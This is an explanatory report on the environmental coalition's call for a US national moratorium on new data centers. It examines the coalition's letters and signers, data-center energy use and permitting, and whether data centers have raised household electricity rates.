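# The Environmental Groups' Call for a National Moratorium on New Data Centers

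## What is a data center, and who decides whether one is built?

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Email, streaming video, bank records and artificial intelligence (AI) services all depend on data centers. On 8 December 2025 more than 230 organizations, convened by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, asked the US Congress to stop the approval and construction of new data centers until adequate regulations exist. A national halt would require a new law, because no federal office approves or refuses data centers as such. Cities, counties, utilities and state agencies make most of the decisions, one project at a time.

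### Inside the building

Scott (2026) puts the number of American data centers at more than 5,400 in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York, but warns that counts vary because the industry has no standard definition of a data center. They range in size from a closet in an office to a warehouse, where one company runs its own machines or rents out space to many customers. The largest belong to cloud providers, which sell computing over the internet.

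The computers in a data center are called servers. They sit in tall racks and answer requests that arrive over fiber-optic cable. An ordinary server uses central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that work through tasks largely in sequence. AI work needs graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialized chips, which do many calculations at once and draw far more power. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that an advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data center CPU. A site devoted to AI may hold tens of thousands of these GPUs.

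Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and chips that overheat slow down or fail. Cooling systems carry the heat away with chilled air, chilled water in pipes, or liquid that runs directly to the chips, and many of them also consume water. Estimates of how much electricity cooling uses vary widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 38 to 40 percent of a site's total, a figure from a consulting firm. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives 31 percent for cooling and power losses together in 2024, and its simulations imply only about 13 percent for sites that serve AI equipment. Large new facilities waste a smaller share of their electricity than small old ones, so the 38 to 40 percent figure probably overstates the overhead of the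 projects now in dispute.

Data centers run day and night, and their owners pay heavily to avoid interruptions. When the grid fails, batteries supply power for a short time, and backup generators, usually diesel, take over if the outage lasts. Owners expect to run these generators only in emergencies and for occasional tests. But they burn fuel on site, and they are the only reason many data centers seek an air pollution permit.

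The industry calls very large data centers "hyperscale." The term commonly refers to a site that has at least 5,000 servers and draws more than about 100 megawatts of power. Some analysts also require 10,000 square feet of floor space, while Scott puts the minimum at 100,000. Current proposals can be much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) notes that one project in Pennsylvania could cover 700 acres with 18 buildings. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and bills in Congress that single out large data centers set their thresholds anywhere from 20 to 100 megawatts.

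### Megawatts and terawatt-hours

Arguments about data centers often switch between units of power and units of energy. Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is the total amount of electricity it uses over time, measured in megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh); 1 TWh is a million megawatt-hours.

A data center that draws a constant 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, or 876,000 megawatt-hours (0.876 TWh) a year. The average US household uses 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year, so the data center uses as much electricity as about 83,000 households, which the Congressional Research Service rounds to 80,000. A 1 GW site would use ten times as much, or 8.76 TWh a year.

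Data centers do not run at their full rating all year, though the household comparison made in nearly every local fight assumes they do. Developers request larger grid connections than they need on average, to leave room for spare equipment and maintenance. Smith and colleagues put average use at around half of the requested connection, but they caution that the documentation is poor. On that assumption, a data center with a 100 MW connection uses about as much electricity in a year as 40,000 households. The utility must still be able to meet the site's highest demand, so the megawatt figure matters for building lines and power plants even where it exaggerates annual consumption.

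### How much electricity data centers use now

The usual baseline is Berkeley Lab's estimate that US data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. The lab's researchers base this on equipment shipments rather than meter readings. They start with the number of servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship each year and use typical lifetimes to estimate how many are running. They multiply by the average power each type draws, add storage and networking equipment, and scale the total up for cooling and other overhead.

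In their June 2026 update, Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total. They also slightly lowered their figures for earlier years, partly because GPU shipments had been smaller than they first thought. Their model shows consumption growing 22 percent to about 234 TWh in 2025, then 29 percent to about 302 TWh in 2026, or roughly 7 percent of US electricity. The 2026 figure is the best available, but it is a projection because the main shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025.

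Other estimates for 2025 are higher. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* reports 256 TWh, or 6 percent of US electricity, citing the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. Canary Media, a clean-energy news site, gives nearly 313 TWh, citing the Energy Institute's annual statistical review. The highest of the three estimates is a third larger than the lowest. No public body collects complete figures. The federal Energy Information Administration received nine responses when it ran a pilot survey of 50 data centers.

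AI accounted for a modest share of data center energy use until recently. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, estimated in 2024 that the share was 10 to 20 percent. The number of servers in US data centers nearly doubled between 2018 and 2024, from 16.3 million to 30.9 million, and only 4.2 million of the 2024 total contained AI chips. Ordinary computing therefore contributed a real part of the growth over that period, although each AI server draws much more power.

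In their main projection, Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030, with AI servers taking 55 percent. Combined with EPRI's estimate of AI's starting share, this implies that AI will cause at least 70 percent of the growth between 2024 and 2030. The calculation is rough, since the two sources may define AI use differently. The research firm BloombergNEF expects AI to play a somewhat smaller role, with nearly half of projected US capacity serving it, according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, a pause on new data centers would mainly affect AI, though it would also block some buildings that store photographs and process payments.

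Berkeley Lab's totals exclude cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared record and receives new coins. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains that the losing miners use electricity too. The Energy Information Administration estimated that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of US electricity in 2023. Including it would raise data centers' share for that year from 4.4 percent to between 5.0 and 6.7 percent. That range is too wide for anyone to say with much confidence how much mining has added to growth in electricity use since then.

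### The approvals a project needs

A developer usually starts with a site, and the city or county's zoning code determines what can be built there. Most codes treat a data center like any other industrial or commercial building. If the zoning already allows such uses, the developer may need little more than building permits. Otherwise, the developer must request a rezoning or a special use permit, which typically requires a public hearing and a vote. Local governments may also negotiate tax agreements, and some states require an environmental review of large projects. Residents have their most direct say while the site is being approved.

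Developers also need electricity, which most prefer to buy from the local utility. Before connecting a large new customer, the utility checks whether the grid can supply it, as *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, another Congressional Research Service report, explains (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). The grid has spare power for most hours of the year, so the utility checks whether the new demand would endanger supply in the few hours when it does not, chiefly on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If it would, the customer waits until new lines or power plants are ready, which typically takes several years longer than building the data center. State utility commissions oversee the process and approve the rates that customers pay.

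The federal role in this step is growing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, and it customarily left the connection of retail customers to the states. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that FERC had never asserted authority over such connections before June 2026. That month, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large customers. *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that FERC did not adopt the single national rule the Department of Energy had wanted. The orders concern how quickly and on what terms a data center joins the grid, and they give FERC no authority to decide whether one should be built.

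Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would rely on power plants that serve the site directly, though only about 2 GW of that generation was running by mid-2026. These plants need their own approvals, and states decide whether to approve most of them. A new nuclear reactor needs a license from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a gas pipeline that is part of the interstate system needs FERC's approval.

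Under the federal Clean Air Act, a developer may need an air permit before installing equipment that could emit pollutants above certain limits. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under plans that the US Environmental Protection Agency has approved. Backup generators generally count as minor sources of pollution because they rarely run. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environmental agency listed 184 air permits for them, nearly all covering diesel backup engines. The Congressional Research Service concludes that most existing data centers have not needed an air permit.

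States may regulate how much water a data center withdraws, and most issue the Clean Water Act permits that limit what it discharges. A developer who wants to fill a wetland needs a separate permit, in most states from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Building on federal land requires the consent of the agency that manages it, and using federal land or money can also trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

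A data center on dry private land that buys its power from the local utility and keeps diesel generators for emergencies may never need a permit from a federal agency. Scott finds no comprehensive federal law on where data centers may go, and the Congressional Research Service finds no universal federal process for their energy infrastructure. A president who wanted to halt construction nationwide would therefore have no general permit to withhold. Federal agencies could hold up projects on public land or in wetlands, but the rest would go ahead unless Congress passed a law to stop them.

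### Moratoriums and bans

A moratorium is a pause on approving or building something that lasts for a set time or until a stated condition is met, unlike a ban, which has no built-in end. New York has used moratoriums with time limits. In 2022 it stopped permits for new cryptocurrency mines for two years while it studied their environmental effects, and in July 2026 it suspended state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to one year. The pause in the national moratorium bill introduced in March 2026 would instead end only when Congress had enacted certain other laws.

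A developer can plan around a one-year delay, but a conditional pause has no end date. If the condition is hard to meet, the pause may last as long as a ban would, whatever its sponsors intend. Moratoriums also differ in which approval they interrupt. A county can stop issuing zoning permits, and New York withholds environmental ones. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered a pause tied to grid connections, pending an audit of the projects in line. Each of these applies only within one jurisdiction, so a developer can look for a site elsewhere.

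By late 2025, disputes over individual projects had reached state legislatures. Scott reports that lawmakers in 22 states introduced data center bills that year, and that the proposals in 12 of those states included protection for electricity customers. People living near existing sites complained of a constant hum, diesel fumes, failing wells and higher bills.

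## What did the letter ask for, and who signed it?

Food & Water Watch gathered many of these complaints into a letter to members of Congress, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*, dated 8 December 2025. It has little more than 300 words of text, followed by several pages of signers. They ask Congress to support "a national moratorium on the approval and construction of new data centers" until it enacts adequate regulations to protect communities, families, health and the environment.

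### Five claims and one demand

The signers blame AI and cryptocurrency for the building boom and list five harms:

- If data centers triple in the next five years, they will use as much electricity as about 30 million households.
- The same tripling would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, for cooling alone.
- Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of the electricity that data centers use.
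- Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, far faster than inflation, and the main cause was data center construction.
- According to "an AI executive," AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in five years and raise unemployment by up to 20 percent.

The first two figures come from Food & Water Watch's own analysis. The press release that accompanied the letter, *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), projects that data centers supporting AI could use 300 TWh of electricity and 720 billion gallons of cooling water a year by 2028. That much electricity would supply about 28 million average homes, which became "about 30 million" in the letter. The press release describes a possible threefold rise in data centers' energy demand between 2023 and 2028, while the letter refers to data centers themselves tripling over the next five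 years. The letter also omits that the water comparison covered only households' indoor use.

The demand leaves the moratorium's scope and duration unclear. It has no minimum size, so on a literal reading it covers a new server room in an office as well as a 700-acre campus. It also has no time limit, and the signers do not say which regulations they would consider adequate or who would judge them, so nobody could tell from the letter when the pause would end. Nor do they say whether "new" includes a project that already has its permits or is half built, which may be the most important question for a developer with a construction loan.

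Mitch Jones, Food & Water Watch's managing director of policy and litigation, suggested on NPR the next day that Congress could give FERC more oversight of data centers, regulate their water use, or make their construction subject to existing federal environmental laws (Brady, 2025, *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction*). No other signer had agreed to these suggestions. Some later coverage made the demand sound more precise than it was. *Coalition demands nationwide moratorium on data centers* (OK Energy Today, 2026) lists standards on energy sourcing, cost allocation, wastewater and siting that the coalition supposedly wanted before construction could resume, but the letter contains no such list.

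The vagueness probably helped attract signers, because groups that disagreed about the right rules could still agree that construction should stop until rules were in place. Food & Water Watch said on the online sign-up form, also titled *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*, that the letter was meant to "draw a line, and show the breadth of opposition."

### The jobs forecast

FedScoop's *Environmental groups to Congress* identifies the "AI executive" as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In an Axios interview published in May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

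The letter misstates the second half of this forecast. With unemployment at about 4 percent, a rise "by up to 20 percent" would take it to 4.8 percent at most. If the signers meant 20 percentage points, the result would be 24 percent, which is higher than any rate Amodei predicted.

Nothing on that scale has happened so far. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers ordinarily lay off more than a million people a month. Goldman does think AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

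These figures are a poor measure of what is happening to new graduates, because a company can stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. Hiring had stalled by November, though AI may not be the reason. Amodei's forecast also has until 2030 to come true. It is still a prediction, so it doesn't fit well in a list of harms that the signers call "increasingly well-established." It also concerns AI's effect on office work, wherever the computers are. Building data centers currently adds jobs, and Goldman estimates that related construction employment is 319,000 above trend. A halt would immediately put many of those jobs at risk, while its later effect on office work is uncertain.

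### Food & Water Watch's campaign

Food & Water Watch had first called for a halt on its own on 23 October 2025, and by its own account was probably the first national organization to do so. Its *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) refers to all new data centers in the headline, but the text limits the demand to "large-scale" ones. By December, the demand no longer included that limit.

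Wenonah Hauter, the group's executive director, argued in October that data centers were arriving in communities already short of water and struggling with utility bills. She said construction should stop while someone examined the potential harm "before it's too late." The group also objected to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which it said was meant to dismantle environmental and land use rules that slow the industry.

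Food & Water Watch expanded its case on 22 January 2026, when it launched a campaign called Stop Data Centers Now. Its announcement, *Breaking News* (2026), argued that communities get little in return for hosting data centers. The group calculated that each data center job created in Virginia over the previous five years had taken $54 million of investment, 168 times the state's average for a job. It put the cost of the state's data center tax exemptions at $673 million in 2022 alone. In March it published a full report, *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers*, which also warned of lost farmland, constant noise, a possible economic crash, and threats to children and democracy.

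Food & Water Watch may not expect the pause to end. In the group's *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), Hauter says that it has "yet to be determined if – not how" the industry can operate safely. Jones made a similar point on NPR in December, saying the country should find out whether it could build data centers without harming the environment, water supplies or electricity customers. If it could not, the moratorium would amount to a ban. The group has sought an outright ban before. It campaigned for years to end fracking, the high-pressure method of extracting natural gas from rock, nationwide, and its allies introduced bills in Congress several times. Brady notes that the effort failed and gas drilling is booming.

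### The 232 signers

The December letter has 232 signers: 35 national organizations, 13 regional ones and 184 listed under 35 states. Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth US and Physicians for Social Responsibility are among the best known. Many of the others are small volunteer groups.

Few of the signers work mainly on data centers. At least seven, including the Ohio Nuclear Free Network and Nuclear Watch South, oppose nuclear power or nuclear waste. About a dozen fight pipelines, fracking or other gas projects. These groups have an interest in data centers because the centers give utilities and technology companies a reason to build gas plants and revive reactors. The health groups include five state or local chapters of Physicians for Social Responsibility, and the religious signers include a church in Tampa and several interfaith climate networks. Green Party committees, two chapters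 of the Democratic Socialists of America and the Democratic committee of Salem, Massachusetts, also signed.

"Environmental groups," the term news reports used, describes the signers only roughly. The sign-up form was open to any nonprofit, faith institution, business, labor union, political club or student group. An acupuncture practice in Florida and a hiking club on Long Island signed. No name on the December list is recognizably a labor union's.

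New York had 52 signers, more than a fifth of the total and four times as many as California, the next largest state. At least a dozen of the 52 are named after the Finger Lakes region or its towns and counties. *Environmental groups demand a nationwide freeze on data center construction* (Dalban, 2025) reports that residents there had already fought cryptocurrency mines and were now facing a proposed AI data center in the town of Lansing. Food & Water Watch issued a separate press release for the New York signers, *50+ New York Groups Call for Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), in which Bridge Rauch of the Clean Air Coalition of Western New York argues that a federal pause would give state and local governments time to write their own rules with their residents.

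Virginia has more than 660 data centers, but its only signer was an arts group called ARTivism Virginia. This does not fit well with what Jones told Davidson (2025) in *Lawmakers oppose greens’ call for data center moratorium*, that groups "directly connected to communities on the ground" were more willing to support a national moratorium than to keep fighting project by project. The Finger Lakes groups match this description, but most of Virginia's many local opponents either were not asked or chose not to sign.

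The signers claim to represent "millions of people in all 50 states." Since the state lists cover only 35 states, the claim must depend on the members of the national organizations. Some of the 232 signers also overlap. Physicians for Social Responsibility appears six times, once for the national body and once for each chapter. Yvonne Taylor is vice president of one signer, Seneca Lake Guardian, and president of another, the National Coalition Against Cryptomining. The list is good evidence that activists in many places and causes dislike data centers, but it doesn't measure how many people agree with them.

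### How the press counted and dated the letter

Most outlets reported "more than 200" or "more than 230" signers. Gizmodo's *250 Environmental Orgs Ask Congress for Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives "more than 250" without explaining the number. Late additions are unlikely to explain the difference, because Food & Water Watch was still using 230 in March 2026. The higher number is probably a mistake or was rounded up.

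There was only one letter, and it went to Congress on 8 December 2025. Milman (2025) covered it for the Guardian that day in *More Than 200 Environmental Groups Demand Halt To New US Datacenters*, and NPR, Inside Climate News and E&E News followed within two days. The story resurfaced in January 2026, when OK Energy Today retold the Guardian's report and Food & Water Watch cited the 230 groups in launching its campaign. Weinschenk, a researcher at the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, mistakenly places the signing in January.

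### The large groups that did not sign

Four of the country's most prominent environmental organizations did not sign the letter: the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Environmental Defense Fund and Earthjustice. Davidson observed that the signers were generally the most progressive green groups and did not include the more center-left ones. The four share many of the signers' complaints about bills and pollution, but they have mostly sought to regulate data centers while construction continues.

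The Sierra Club's national position, set out in *Data Centers*, is that data centers should "grow responsibly." It wants them to pay for all the electricity they need, disclose their power and water use, and buy the vast majority of their power from renewable sources. It would try to stop individual projects that don't. NRDC takes a similar view. In *A Better Path to Managing Data Center Load Growth*, McKenna Beck, lead author of an NRDC report on the subject, argues that "done right," the industry can have its data centers while customers' bills stay in check. The report recommends that any state offering incentives to data centers attach conditions to protect consumers and the environment.

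The Environmental Defense Fund works mainly through state utility commissions. In Texas, which has about 335 data centers and at least 247 more in development, it has pressed regulators to make sure the new ones pay their fair share (Environmental Defense Fund, 2026). It also sent expert witnesses to a North Carolina hearing on how to handle large customers (Environmental Defense Fund, *How to make the data center buildout in North Carolina cleaner*).

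Among the groups that did not sign the letter, Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, came closest to endorsing a pause. It said it was "pleased" with New York's July pause and urged the state to make future data centers pay for their own energy needs. Earthjustice has also backed a joint letter. Its *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center* describes how more than 130 organizations signed one against a data center bill in less than 24 hours.

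Some Sierra Club chapters have gone further than the national organization. In February 2026 the Michigan chapter of the Sierra Club (2026) called for a temporary halt to all data center development in the state until legislators agreed on a comprehensive plan. The Georgia chapter of the Sierra Club (2026) followed in October, after 20 data center bills had failed in the state legislature that year. Its conditions for lifting a moratorium are far more specific than anything in the December letter. They include an end to secret contracts, a special rate class for large customers, clean energy for all new demand, repeal of the state's sales tax exemption, and community investment of at least $1 million per megawatt, or at least $100 million for a 100 MW data center.

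Other national groups backed some form of pause in 2026. The climate organization 350.org did not sign the December letter, although eight local groups using the 350 name did. In July it called for a halt to new data centers and their tax incentives. According to *350.org US calls for moratorium on new data centers* (2026), it would lift the halt only for data centers that ran on new, round-the-clock renewable power, paid for their own infrastructure and gave neighbors a direct benefit such as bill rebates. The Wilderness Society endorsed a moratorium in October, but only on public lands. Its policy director, Dan Hartinger, explained in Heatmap News' *Why the Wilderness Society Backs a Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that the broader debate about AI data centers was outside the society's mission. The National Wildlife Federation asked only for safeguards. The resolution from its June annual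 meeting, included in its *Data Centers* (2026), calls for new rules and a more transparent permitting process.

### The June letter

On 11 June 2026 Food & Water Watch sent Congress a second letter, with more than 520 signers. The press release, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), describes it as a call to stop new "hyperscale" data centers, which would be a much narrower demand than the one in December. But the letter itself (Food & Water Watch, 2026) does not use that word and still asks for a halt to all "new data centers," regardless of size. The campaign evidently now sees large sites as its target, but it did not ask the signers to agree to a size limit.

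Most of the wording is the same as in December, including the household comparisons and the garbled jobs forecast. In a new item, the signers describe data centers on Tribal lands as a strain on resources and accuse generative AI of misrepresenting Tribal languages and history. The claim about electricity rates now covers a longer period. The signers say residential prices rose 31 percent from 2020 to 2025, compared with 4 percent in the previous five years, and again blame data centers for most of the increase. The letter names no legislation, as Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) points out, although the moratorium bill was already before the Senate.

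The list of signers changed more than the text. In December only one group, No Data Center FLX in the Finger Lakes, had data centers in its name. By June ten did, including Alaskans Against Data Centers and Pennsylvania's Prevent East Vincent Data Center Development. Indiana went from two signers to 19, many of them county groups formed to protect one place. New York's share of the signers fell to about a sixth. A local of the American Federation of Government Employees also joined, along with national organizations such as Clean Water Action, the Center for Constitutional Rights and Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies. The Sierra Club, NRDC, the Environmental Defense Fund and Earthjustice again did not sign.

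Some of the growth came from existing networks. Third Act, an organization of activists over 60, accounts for 35 entries through its chapters and working groups, up from two in December. At least four groups appear twice, so the number of separate signers is probably just under 520. The list still more than doubled in six months, and much of the increase came from places where people were fighting a particular project.

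The same day, Food & Water Watch and seven other organizations launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share resources among local campaigns and press for a national halt. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) lists the coalition's other coordinating committee members, including Third Act, GreenLatinos, MediaJustice and Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition. The announcement urges readers to support the moratorium bill, which the June letter did not mention. Its slogan is "No New Data Centers!", again with no mention of size. Sierra Magazine's *The Data Center Buildout Will Soon Face Congressional Opposition* (2026) reports that Food & Water Watch held a rally outside the Capitol in November 2026, where campaigners were delivering more than 250,000 petition signatures for a national moratorium.

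## Are data centers raising household electricity bills?

Higher electricity bills are probably the harm on the December signers' list that most households would notice. Household rates rose from 2021 to 2024 by about the 21.3 percent the signers cited, but most of that increase kept pace with inflation, and data centers were not the main cause nationally. The case against data centers is much stronger from June 2025, when they began adding roughly $10 a month to household bills across a large part of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

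### Did rates rise 21.3 percent?

The signers gave no source for the figure. The nearest official match is the average residential price from the Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's *Table 2.4. Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers* lists 13.66 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2021, and EIA gives 16.48 cents for 2024, an increase of 20.6 percent. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) also puts the rise at roughly 20 percent.

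The signers referred to "electricity rates" in general, but only households saw an increase close to 21.3 percent:

| Customers | 2021 (cents per kWh) | 2024 (cents per kWh) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 13.66 | 16.48 | 20.6% |
| Commercial | 11.22 | 12.75 | 13.6% |
| Industrial | 7.18 | 8.13 | 13.2% |
| All customers | 11.10 | 12.94 | 16.6% |

The Consumer Price Index, the main measure of US inflation, rose 15.8 percent between the same two years. After inflation, the household price rose about 4 percent, the average for all customers rose less than 1 percent, and commercial and industrial prices fell slightly.

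A household using the average 10,566 kWh a year would have paid about $120 a month in 2021 and $145 in 2024. If the price had only matched inflation, the 2024 bill would have been $139. The extra $6 a month matters to a family already behind on its bills, but the signers' phrase "drastically outpacing inflation" overstates the increase. National averages hide large differences, however. Resources' *What's Happening to Electricity Affordability in Five Charts* notes that a few regions had real increases of more than 10 percent, and that households whose wages had not kept up felt the rise most.

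Starting the comparison in 2021 also makes the increase look larger, because household electricity had just become slightly cheaper in real terms. Its price rose 4.3 percent that year while consumer prices rose 4.7 percent, according to EIA's *During 2021, U.S. retail electricity prices rose at fastest rate since 2008* (2022). EIA's *Retail electricity prices closely tracked inflation over the last 10 years* reports that residential prices rose less than 1 percent in real terms between 2013 and 2023.

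The June letter's figures, increases of 31 percent for 2020 to 2025 and 4 percent for the five years before, come from Food & Water Watch's analysis of EIA data, and both are about right. But consumer prices rose roughly 24 percent in the later period and 9 percent in the earlier one, so general inflation explains most of the difference. The group has also been inconsistent about the cause. Both of its letters blamed data centers, but *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), which it published between them, says only that higher demand "can raise" residential rates.

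### What a household pays for

Most of an electricity bill is the rate, in cents per kWh, multiplied by the amount the household uses. The rate covers four main costs:

- **Generation:** the fuel and power plants that produce the electricity.
- **Capacity:** payments to power plants for being available when demand is highest. Some regions buy capacity in a separate auction, while elsewhere it is part of the cost of generation.
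- **Transmission:** the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances.
- **Distribution:** the local poles, wires and transformers that bring it to homes.

In much of the country, one utility owns both the power plants and the wires. State regulators approve rates meant to cover its costs, including a permitted profit on its investments. They usually revise rates every few years, so a new cost can take a while to reach customers. In other states, including most of the Northeast, the local utility owns only the wires and buys power on the wholesale market. Changes in market prices reach those customers much sooner.

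Regulators also decide how to divide the costs among residential, commercial and industrial customers. A household's rate can therefore rise faster than a factory's even when the utility's total costs grow slowly.

### How one data center can raise or lower the rate

A new data center adds to a utility's sales and may add to its costs. The effect on other customers' rates depends on which grows by a larger percentage. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its existing plants and lines and sells 10 TWh of electricity, so customers pay 10 cents per kWh toward those fixed costs. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW adds 0.876 TWh of sales. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the $1 billion is spread over more electricity, and the charge falls to about 9.2 cents. If the utility has to spend another $150 million a year on new plants and lines, the charge rises to nearly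 10.6 cents. The charge would stay at 10 cents if the added spending were $87.6 million a year.

Electricity rates have sometimes fallen as demand grew. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a state where oil and gas operations and other businesses increased demand for electricity. Cheap gas and renewable power were plentiful there, and utilities kept prices low by spreading their fixed costs over more sales.

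The example assumes that everyone pays the same average rate. But a data center that negotiates a discount may pay less than it costs to serve, and the utility may try to recover the difference from households. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argue this is probably happening. They cite an earlier case involving the utility Duke, which Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes as effectively a $325 million subsidy from consumers. Martin said it was not "a far reach" to think that data centers benefit in the same way.

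That is an inference from how utilities have behaved, and outsiders have trouble checking it. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills* (2025) cites a review of nearly 50 regulatory proceedings, which found that contracts between utilities and data center developers are often confidential. Many states are now adopting large-load tariffs, which are special rates meant to make large electricity users such as data centers pay the costs they cause.

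New power lines may also add to household bills. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) cited a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that customers had paid more than $4 billion to connect data centers to the grid. Utilities recover these costs over decades, so the effect on any one year's bills is much smaller than the total. Because repayment takes so long, the remaining customers may have to finish paying for equipment built to serve a data center that closes early or never reaches its planned size.

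A data center can also raise prices even if it pays for every power line it needs. In a wholesale market, the most expensive power plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all the others. If a large new customer adds enough demand that a more expensive plant has to run, everyone who buys from that market pays more.

Food & Water Watch makes a similar argument about data centers that bring their own power. If a developer takes over the output of an existing plant, other customers have to find a replacement and may have to cover more of the cost of the transmission system. Exelon, which owns several utilities, told federal regulators that exempting one 480 MW customer beside a power plant from grid charges would shift $121 million a year to residential customers, or $25.57 per household (about $2 a month). Exelon collects those charges, so it had a reason to make the exemption look expensive.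 The objection is weaker when a developer builds a new plant, since that leaves existing supplies for everyone else.

### Did data centers cause the 2021–2024 increase?

The timing counts against the signers' explanation. The average residential price rose by 2.82 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2021 and 2024, and nearly half of that increase came in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom, only at the end of November that year. Natural gas, the largest source of US electricity, became much more expensive in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Data centers were already expanding, but their biggest increases in electricity use came later, including an estimated 22 percent in 2025.

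The most useful study of the causes is *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. It extends research the lab published in *The Electricity Journal* in 2025. The study used public data to compare how prices and utility costs changed in different states between 2019 and 2025. It found that the main driver was utilities' spending on the grid, mostly to replace aging equipment and protect against extreme weather. Natural gas prices, recovery from storms and wildfires, and state energy policies also contributed.

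Utility Dive (2026) reports that residential electricity rates rose 33 percent from 2019 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones. At least part of this gap has a simpler explanation than households subsidizing data centers. Homes depend on local distribution networks, where spending has grown quickly, while many large customers connect directly to high-voltage lines.

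The researchers also found that the average price for all customers, adjusted for inflation, was 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019. Nearly all of that increase came after the period covered in the December letter, with prices rising 2.6 percent between 2024 and 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review that Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy produced with support from Google's charitable arm, likewise reports that prices tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then outpaced it in 2025, for reasons that varied by region.

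The Berkeley Lab researchers found that electricity prices, presumably adjusted for inflation, generally fell between 2019 and 2025 in the states where data centers grew most, with some exceptions. If data centers were the main cause of higher prices, those states should have had the largest increases. But developers look for places with cheap electricity and spare capacity, so prices there might have fallen anyway, and data centers could have made power more expensive than it would otherwise have been. The comparison is still strong evidence against a large effect everywhere.

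The Congressional Research Service relied on the Berkeley Lab study in May 2026 when it concluded that data centers had not had a major influence on prices in most of the country. It suggested that higher sales may have helped some utilities keep rates down, but warned that the pattern might not last. Lightman (2026), in *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s Congress under siege*, quotes the agency as finding "little evidence" that data center demand was affecting rates nationwide. Members of Congress have good reason to trust the agency's judgment, but it was interpreting the Berkeley Lab evidence, not conducting an independent study.

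Industry and advocacy groups have reached similar conclusions with weaker evidence. The Institute for Energy Research's *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026), from a free-market think tank, reports no significant correlation between the number of data centers in a state and its electricity prices. That count treats a small server building the same as a 1 GW campus, so this is weak evidence about the effect of demand. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), written for the utilities' trade association, found only one case in which data centers had triggered a rate increase. It attributes higher rates in the Northeast to wholesale power prices and in California to wildfires, with rooftop solar subsidies possibly adding to some bills.

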